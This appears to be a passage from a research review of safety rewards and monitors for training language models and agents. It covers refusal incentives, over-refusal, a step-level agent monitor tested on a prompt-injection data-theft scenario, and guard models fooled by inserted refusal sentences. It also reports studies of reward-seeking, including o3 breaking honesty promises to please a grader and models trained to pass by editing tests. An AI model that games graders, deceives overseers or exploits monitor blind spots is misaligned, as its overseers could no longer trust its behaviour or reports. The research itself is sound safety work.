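Under the guard-only reward, a refusal earns the maximum reward in both cases. No answer can score higher, and the guard may wrongly flag a helpful one. If it flags one good answer in twenty, answering earns 0.95 on average and refusing earns 1. The hybrid reward penalises refusal, even for harmful requests, and favours a safe and useful reply.

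The hybrid reward also makes the model take risks. Suppose the model attempts a safe reply, which scores 1 if the guard judges it safe and −10 if the guard judges it unsafe. If the probability of an unsafe judgment is p, the attempt scores 1 − 11p on average. A refusal scores −5, so attempting is better unless p exceeds 55%. If the penalty for unsafe answers were 100 instead of 10, the model should refuse once p exceeds 6%.

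Qwen tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, also from WildJailbreak. To avoid rewarding and testing with the same monitor, the team used two other judges: WildGuard, a guard model from another group, and Qwen's own much larger Qwen3-235B. These are the results without written reasoning:

| | Original | Guard-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers according to WildGuard | 35.3% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
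| Unsafe answers according to Qwen3-235B | 52.5% | 0.3% | 13.5% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Arena-Hard (quality of answers) | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 |

The guard-only model learned to refuse nearly everything. The two judges' estimates of how often the hybrid model is unsafe differ by a factor of seven. The hybrid model often engages with a harmful request without refusing it, and such replies are presumably harder to classify than flat refusals.

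Most of the test prompts are harmful and deserve a refusal, so the refusal rate doesn't measure over-refusal. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones. The hybrid model refused about 117 prompts in total, but Qwen doesn't report how many of these were harmless. General ability held up fairly well, although the hybrid model's GPQA score in thinking mode fell from 55.9 to 51.2.

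### Rewarding harmful reasoning, or penalising it

When a model reasons before answering, a monitor can judge both the reasoning and the answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, suspect that the reasoning of safety-trained models is often a "rubber stamp" for a refusal already decided. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open-weight models. The reasoning rarely explored anything harmful, and when it did, the answer tended to be more harmful too.

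Their remedy is to reward the model for harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer. The idea is that a model that works out what a harmful reading of a request would involve can better tell whether the request is really harmful. The monitor is OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that scores text for several kinds of harm. If M is the highest of these scores, the rewards on a harmful prompt are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min(M_{\text{reasoning}},\, 0.3), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - M_{\text{answer}}$$

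The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive for extreme content. On harmless prompts, the model earns a reward for helpful answers that don't refuse.

Adding the reward for harmful reasoning to the reward for safe answers failed. The reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts got worse. When Kim and Kumar stopped training on attempts whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, which defeated the purpose. The sum doesn't distinguish reward earned by the reasoning from reward earned by the answer. For instance, harmful reasoning (0.3) with a somewhat harmful answer (0.7) adds up to 1, and so does harmless reasoning (0) with a fully safe answer (1). Training worked once the reasoning and the answer were rewarded separately.

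The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Kumar measured its safety by how often it withstood two automated jailbreak methods, and its compliance by how often it answered harmless prompts that look dangerous. They combined the two rates into a score of 0.930. The same base model scored 0.892 when trained with a reward for the answer alone and 0.910 with the sum of both rewards. These gaps are hard to judge because the score is a quadratic mean, which gives more weight to the higher rate. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, with a safety of 1 and a compliance of 0. The paper reports the separate rates only as points on a graph.

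In another test, an attacker began the model's reasoning with a few harmful sentences. On the harmful prompts in ClearHarm, SEAR's answers then averaged 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the answer-only reward, 0.894 for the sum and 0.610 for the ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B. On a second set of prompts, the figures were 0.815, 0.769, 0.798 and 0.677, in the same order. Most of the gain over the ordinary model therefore came from safety training in general, and keeping the rewards separate was only slightly better than summing them. The Moderation API, which had supplied the reward, again scored the answers. On five tests of general ability, SEAR had the highest average of the three trained versions.

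The method's obvious drawback is that the reasoning itself can be harmful. In one printed example, SEAR's reasoning lays out a blackmail scheme, including which threats to make, before the final answer declines to help. Kim and Kumar focus mainly on the final answer, but a user who can read the reasoning can get the plan from it despite the refusal.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, take the opposite view and treat harmful reasoning as a violation. On harmful prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o gives four scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is their sum:

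- The reasoning identifies the risks in the request without going into harmful detail.
- Neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful content.
- The reasoning and the answer agree with each other.
- The answer offers useful, safe advice as well as refusing.

They call these rewards "verifiable", a word usually reserved for checks such as running a program or comparing a number. Here, GPT-4o's judgement determines the reward. To make its judgement more reliable, another model writes a guideline for each prompt in advance, listing for example the risks that good reasoning should mention. The guidelines reduced the grader's average error, measured against human scores, from 0.16 to 0.10.

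The grader doesn't have to be safe itself. Sun and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-7B as the grader, although it gave safe answers to only 72.5% of the harmful test prompts. The model it graded reached 97.5%. Recognising a harmful answer when given a guideline seems easier than resisting a jailbreak.

To protect general ability, the method mixes mathematics and programming problems into the training and compares two directions of change in the model's parameters. One, $g_s$, improves safety, and the other, $g_r$, improves reasoning. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the program removes the conflicting part of the safety step:

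$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

In an example with two parameters, where $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-2, 3)$, the inner product is −2 and the corrected step is (0, 3). This step still improves safety but no longer moves the first parameter in the direction that harms reasoning. Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the corrected steps don't harm reasoning. Smaller effects remain and can add up over many steps.

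Without further measures, the trained model refused nearly half of the harmless prompts that looked harmful. Sun and colleagues therefore added three rewards for harmless prompts: one for reasoning that concludes the request is harmless, one for an answthat agrees with that reasoning, and one for a helpful answer. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. STAR-1 and SafeChain are earlier methods that train the model to imitate written examples of safe reasoning.

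| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.7% | 48.3% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 40.7% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 5.7% |
| SAVeR² without over-refusal rewards | 47.7% | 1.0% |
| SAVeR² with over-refusal rewards | 22.3% | 4.0% |

The extra rewards more than halved over-refusal but quadrupled the rate of unsafe answers. The final model beats STAR-1 on both measures, though it still refuses almost five times as many harmless prompts as the original model did.

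Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the "safety tax", the loss of general ability through safety training. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over five tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8, but its score on LiveCodeBench dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%, meaning it solved ten fewer of the 166 problems. The averages of the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models rose slightly. These figures probably describe the version that refuses half of all harmless prompts that look suspicious, because the safety scores reported with them are identical to that version's.

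### A monitor that judges every step of an agent

Once a model can act, its actions become a greater danger than its text. Sending a file can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the file contains, who receives it and whether the agent had permission. A guard model trained on chat is bad at judging such actions. In tests reported in *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 75.6% of unsafe agent runs and flagged about half of the safe ones.

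Gu and colleagues trained the monitor itself. Before each action, their monitor, StepSafe, reads the task, the access rules, the agent's record so far and its proposed action. It writes brief reasoning, then chooses between letting the agent continue, asking for clarification and stopping the agent. StepSafe reads the agent's record directly, whereas a finite-state safeguard would store the relevant history in its state.

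The right choice depends on timing. Suppose an agent is writing a sales report. At step 3 it opens a document with a hidden instruction to send customer records to an outside address. It looks up the address at step 4, copies the protected records at step 5, attaches them to an email at step 6 and sends it at step 7. StepSafe's rewards for this run would be:

| Step | Situation | Continue | Ask | Stop |
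|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No visible risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3–4 | Risk visible, no rule broken yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | The action breaks a rule | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 6 | Rule broken, harm still preventable | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 7 | Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

During training, the monitor responds several times to the same step. The program calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other responses from that response's reward. If three responses at step 4 are "continue", "ask" and "stop", their advantages are −1.75, +1.25 and +0.5. Because the program scores each step separately, a mistake at step 7 can't lower the credit for a correct "continue" at step 1. It would if the program scored the whole run at once. Most steps in a typical run are harmless, so the program gives harmless and dangerous steps equal total weight.

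Like a chatbot, a monitor can be overcautious, and it can't learn from violation labels why a suspicious-looking action is fine. StepSafe therefore learns from its own false alarms. When several are similar, the model writes a rule explaining why such actions are harmless. The program keeps the rule only if it clears at least half of the sampled false alarms and none of the similar known violations. A copy of the model, given these rules and the correct answers, then guides the training word by word.

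Gu and colleagues tested the monitors on 4,033 recorded runs from five test sets. *Missed harm* is the share of unsafe runs in which the monitor didn't intervene in time, and *utility* is the share of safe runs in which it didn't intervene. J combines the two so that a monitor that always or never intervenes scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

| Monitor | Utility | Missed harm | J |
|---|---|---|---|
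| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 48.7% | 75.6% | −7.6 |
| ShieldAgent | 34.7% | 4.7% | 30.8 |
| StepGuard | 78.5% | 32.7% | 46.2 |
| StepSafe (4B) | 80.0% | 27.6% | 53.0 |
| StepSafe (8B) | 74.8% | 21.7% | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 21.0% | 55.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.5% | 22.2% | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5% | 18.0% | 66.6 |

ShieldAgent misses little because it flags almost everything. StepGuard, the best earlier open monitor, also judges single steps. The larger StepSafe performs almost exactly like GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that annotated its training data, so it may have learned about as much as it could from those annotations.

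Most of the improvement came from supervised training on annotated examples, which raised the J of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model from 28.5 to 46.2. The timed rewards then raised it to 51.9, and the lessons from false alarms raised it to 53.0. The last stage helped more on a harder test, which paired each unsafe run with a safe run of the same task. The share of pairs in which the monitor judged both runs correctly rose from 68.2% to 75.5%.

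In 59% of unsafe runs, the smaller StepSafe first intervened at the last possible step or the one before. Gu and colleagues count earlier interventions as a fault, although their reward favours asking as soon as a risk is visible. The runs are recordings, so the agent can't react and the test can't show what happens after an intervention. StepSafe works like a shield here. Its verdicts could also serve as reward for training an agent, but Gu and colleagues did not try this.

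### New prompts, mostly old rules

PSL is meant to help an agent follow new rules, but the later work on language models provides little evidence about whether it does. Qwen trained and tested on different prompts from the same collection. Kim and Kumar went further by using main test sets that do not appear in the training data and jailbreaks tailored to the finished models, but what counted as harmful stayed the same between training and testing.

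Sun and colleagues used FalseReject, a collection of harmless prompts, for both training and testing, but this doesn't seem to have inflated the result. Over-refusal fell from 65% to 39% on FalseReject. It fell by a larger proportion on two sets which weren't used in training, from 36% to 18% on OKTest and from 42% to 10% on XSTest. They also tested moral reasoning, which the training didn't cover. Their model scored 74.6 and STAR-1 scored 69.2, but without a score for the original model, it is unclear whether their safety training improved this skill or just damaged it less than STAR-1's did.

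StepSafe is the most likely to handle a new rule, because its input includes the access rules. Gu and colleagues tested it on runs from different collections than its training runs, but they did not withhold any type of violation from training to test whether StepSafe could detect it. With the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues, a new policy requires new propositions or weights, and the chat model must be trained again.

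Qwen's own tests of its guard model show that rules about what counts as unsafe differ in practice. The 8-billion-parameter version agrees best with the labels of the Aegis prompt set if "controversial" counts as unsafe (an F1 score of 91.4, against 76.0 if it counts as safe). It agrees best with the labels of another set, ToxicChat, if "controversial" counts as safe (82.8, against 68.9). A chat model trained with either setting learns that setting's rule. None of the studies in this group then switched the setting and measured how much more training the chat model needed. Omi and colleagues attempted that experiment on a very small scale with GPT-2.

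## What does the agent learn when the monitor is wrong?

An agent that learns from a monitor's verdicts also learns from the wrong ones. A verdict can be wrong because the designer left a hazard out of the rule or because a detector misclassifies the situation. Even when neither happens, the agent may learn to satisfy the monitor without learning to avoid the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

### A hazard without a label

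A safeguard gives no penalty for an unlabeled hazard, so the claim by Omi and colleagues that formal shaping leaves no room for reward misspecification can hold only for the written rule. The safeguard's penalties for other hazards can even make the problem worse.

Suppose the middle cell of the top row on the lava floor is a pit that damages the robot without stopping it, and the designer has no label for pits. Without a penalty for lava, the best policy takes the edge route and never enters the pit. With a penalty of 10, the best policy takes the detour, which reduces falls into lava from 14.3% of trips to 0.8% but sends the robot into the pit on nearly every trip. Neither a larger penalty for lava nor a more elaborate machine that reads the same labels would help.

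The monitor's records would look excellent even when it was wrong, so the designer needs a measure that wasn't used in training, like the hidden scores in DeepMind's gridworlds. That measure can count outcomes, such as repair bills, so nobody has to anticipate specific hazards such as pits.

### One false alarm

PSL allows for uncertain labels. Omi and colleagues mention a self-driving car that labels something a pedestrian with some probability. At each step, however, the program draws one set of labels from these probabilities and uses it to update the safeguard's state, which doesn't record the uncertainty. If a harmless cell has a 1% chance of being labeled lava, one visit in a hundred, on average, puts the safeguard in a rejecting state that no later reading can undo.

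If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a safe episode of 100 steps avoids them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The safeguard wrongly marks the other 63% of safe episodes as unsafe. To reduce that share to 5%, the detector could raise a false alarm only about once in 2,000 steps.

After a false alarm, the agent receives the penalty at every step, whether it walks on bare floor or into real lava, so it has no reason to be careful. This matters after training too, because a PSL policy depends on the safeguard's state. One misreading can put a well-trained agent in a state where caution never increased its reward during training.

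False alarms can also make the riskier route look better. The table gives expected returns on the lava floor if every alarm, true or false, ends the episode with a reward of −10:

| False alarms per step | Edge route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95 | 4.45 |
| 1% | 3.34 | 3.60 |
| 2% | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| 5% | 1.13 | 0.66 |

The detour takes two more moves, and each move is another chance of a false alarm. When the false-alarm rate is above about 2%, the agent earns more reward on the edge route, even though it actually falls in on one trip in seven.

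Misreadings can also grant permission by mistake, and this error is permanent too. The safeguard permits the agent to enter lava after reading "wood" and then "workbench". If each of these labels has a 1% chance of appearing by mistake at any step, and "lava" never does, an agent that has collected nothing will have permission to enter lava by the end of 26% of 100-step episodes.

### Missed violations

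If a detector misses 30% of falls at random, a penalty of 10 has the same average effect as a penalty of 7. A designer who knows the miss rate can compensate by raising the penalty to 14.3. Otherwise, a penalty that was barely large enough becomes too small. On the lava floor, the detour is the better route if the penalty for a fall is above about 5. A penalty of 6 would therefore work with a perfect detector but not with this one, which reduces its average effect to 4.2.

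The correction fails if the agent can tell when the detector will miss. Suppose the detector misses every fall in dim light and none in bright light, and 30% of trips take place in dim light. The average miss rate is still 30%, but with a penalty of 10, an agent that can sense the light level will learn to take the edge route in dim light and the detour in bright light. It then falls in during about 4.9% of trips, and the detector misses 88% of those falls. Raising the penalty doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the agent never receives the penalty in dim light. The original estimate of 30% was accurate for an agent that ignored the light, but it doesn't hold for the trained agent.

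### Monitors that allow for doubt

One remedy is for the monitor to keep a probability for each state the safeguard might be in and update these probabilities with every reading. Parac and colleagues similarly use degrees of belief in the labels to learn and run reward machines in noisy environments.

Suppose a robot enters lava on one step in 200. The detector notices 70% of these entries and raises a false alarm on 1% of other steps. After an alarm, the probability of a real violation is

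$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.7}{0.005 \times 0.7 + 0.995 \times 0.01} \approx 0.26$$

PSL would impose the full penalty at this point, while a monitor that tracks its uncertainty could impose 26% of it. Later evidence could change that figure. For example, a robot that drives on normally for ten more steps is probably not in lava. If the monitor also imposes a tiny penalty when the detector does not go off, to allow for missed entries, the average penalty matches the true rate of violations. But the calculation starts from the robot's current rate of one in 200, which the designer has to estimate again as training changes the robot's behaviour.

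Another remedy is to use several detectors. The next table assumes three, each with 1% false alarms and 30% misses:

| The safeguard registers a violation if | Safe 100-step episodes condemned | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| The only detector reports one | 63% | 30% |
| Any of three detectors reports one | 95% | 2.7% |
| At least two of three report one | 2.9% | 21.6% |
| All three report one | 0.01% | 65.7% |

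A majority vote nearly eliminates false alarms but only modestly reduces misses. These figures hold only if the detectors fail independently. Three cameras that all fail in dim light are no better than one, and three guard models trained on the same flawed data may share a weakness.

### Guard models that trust an apology

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found such a weakness. They first examined two widely used training sets for guard models. In WildGuardMix, about half of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". Developers often collect harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without such training. A guard can therefore do well on these data by treating words of refusal as a sign of safety.

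To test whether guards do this, the team took harmful answers, 282 from one test set and 394 from another, and inserted a sentence of refusal without changing the rest. They tried three such sentences, including "I cannot fulfill your request", and three control sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris". An answer counts as a failure if the guard flagged the original but called it unharmful after at least one of the three insertions. The results below are for sentences at the start of the answer, in the smaller test set:

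| Guard model | Training data | Failures with refusal sentences | Failures with control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B) | Based on Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

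WildGuard originally flagged only 67% of the harmful answers, so the refusal sentences undid more than half of its detections. More complete refusals had more effect. "I cannot" caused failures in 4.6% of cases, and "I cannot fulfill your request" in 21.4%. Smaller versions of a guard were generally easier to fool, which is a drawback of using a small guard to make training cheaper.

Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers, many of which explain the danger or offer other help. The low failure rates of the last two guards are therefore consistent with the training data causing the problem, although the guards also differ in other ways.

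A chat model could exploit this weakness if a guard supplied its reward. Under Qwen's guard-only reward, a harmful answer that fools the guard earns 1 instead of 0. The hybrid reward protects against this somewhat by penalising refusals, but a guard can miss the harm without classifying the answer as a refusal. On average, each refusal sentence fooled the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on only 3% of harmful answers. The guard also switched its other verdict from compliance to refusal in just 19% of those cases. Most of the others would presumably have earned their full helpfulness score.

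Feng, Zang and colleagues inserted the sentences themselves, so their study doesn't show that a chat model would learn this trick in training. But WildGuard was also much more lenient than the other judge of Qwen's hybrid model, and the same trick may explain part of the difference.

The team also reduced the problem without retraining the guards, by suppressing a few internal components linked to it. Across seven guards, the average failure rate for sentences at the start fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. A separate evaluation is still needed after a known weakness is repaired, because training a model on a detector's verdict can make that detector less informative about the model.

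### Learning to please the grader

An agent can learn to avoid whatever the monitor penalises, rather than to avoid harm, even if the monitor is accurate throughout training. The two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the monitor is accurate.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these apart in language models. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training or a monitor that watches the finished model. A PSL agent with a table of values has no such beliefs, so the definition doesn't apply to it, even though its caution depends on the safeguard's state.

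The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give two copies of a model opposite beliefs:

1. They write thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped.
2. They train one copy on each set. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want and never how an AI system behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
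3. They give both copies the same test and compare how often each shows a behaviour $f$, such as breaking a promise to finish a task.

If $R$ is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{leadership wants } f)$$

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)), and in each case the other party wants the opposite. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

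Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

For the honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then has to break the promise to complete a programming task. The team tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

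| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards task completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

So the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, which tempts the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also measured trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. This difference makes it less likely that the increase came simply from later versions absorbing the documents better. However, the increase was clear in only two of the four main tests, and the other two gave mixed results.

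Another of their experiments shows the effect of training with a flawed monitor. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks it could pass by editing the tests. On one measure of programming style, the beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points on average and the trained model's by 86. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model seems to have learned something broader than that trick. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the same kind of training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15.

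The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two results are compatible if reward-seeking requires more reinforcement learning than Olmo received, or a different kind.

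### Do many tasks teach safety or reward-seeking?

PSL and meta-learning rely on the hope that an agent trained on many tasks will learn a general sense of safety, but it might learn to seek reward instead. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy mathematical model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough.

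A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a strategy's weight grows by 10% on each training step where it earns reward, and the agent trains for 100 steps, divided equally between tasks. Each task has its own useful habit, such as "avoid orange cells", which starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy "find out what the monitor rewards".

| Number of tasks | Growth of each task's habit | Growth of the general strategy | Final weight of the general strategy relative to each habit |
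|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 13,781 | × 13,781 | 0.001 |
| 2 | × 117 | × 13,781 | 0.12 |
| 5 | × 6.7 | × 13,781 | 2.0 |
| 10 | × 2.6 | × 13,781 | 5.3 |

The general strategy gains from all 100 steps, while each habit gains only from the steps on its own task. This happens only if learning on one task carries over to the others, as a comment on *Physics of RL* also points out. PSL has separate parameters for each safeguard state, which would limit the effect.

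The same calculation favours a general sense of safety, since avoiding harm also earns reward on every task. Variety alone doesn't determine which of these general strategies will prevail, but over a long training run, even rare errors by the monitor can. Suppose the monitor is wrong on 1% of steps, and on those steps only an agent that follows the monitor earns the reward. Over 5,000 steps, the weight on reward-seeking gets 50 extra increases of 10%, which multiplies it by 117 relative to the weight on a sense of safety.

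What the agent learns also depends on what it had learned before reinforcement learning began. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasises this because a reward for good behaviour doesn't determine the reasoning that produces it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied agents that had learned one or more tasks in sequence, as PSL agents do. Across more than 100 training sequences and 250 unfamiliar environments, it found that salient features drive what agents carry over. An agent might therefore learn to avoid the colour orange instead of lava, because the colour stands out.

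Other evidence supports the hopeful view. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) describes a model rewarded for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated the main results with GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

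Better benchmark scores don't show which strategy a model has learned, because a reward-seeking model would also behave well whenever it expects a grader to check. A more informative test would vary what the model believes about the monitor while keeping the harm the same. Researchers could train copies of a model on one, ten or a hundred tasks, using the same amount of compute for each copy, then give each a new task with an obvious hazard. They would use the method of Højmark and colleagues to lead some copies to believe that the monitor detects this hazard and others to believe that it doesn't. They would then count actual harm with a measure not used in training.

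The test needs a hazard that the agent can recognise without the monitor, unlike the punished shortcut in the Absent Supervisor gridworld. If training on varied tasks teaches a general sense of safety, copies of the agent trained on more tasks should avoid the hazard whether or not they expect the monitor to detect it. If it teaches the agent to seek reward, behaviour should depend more on that expectation as the number of training tasks grows.
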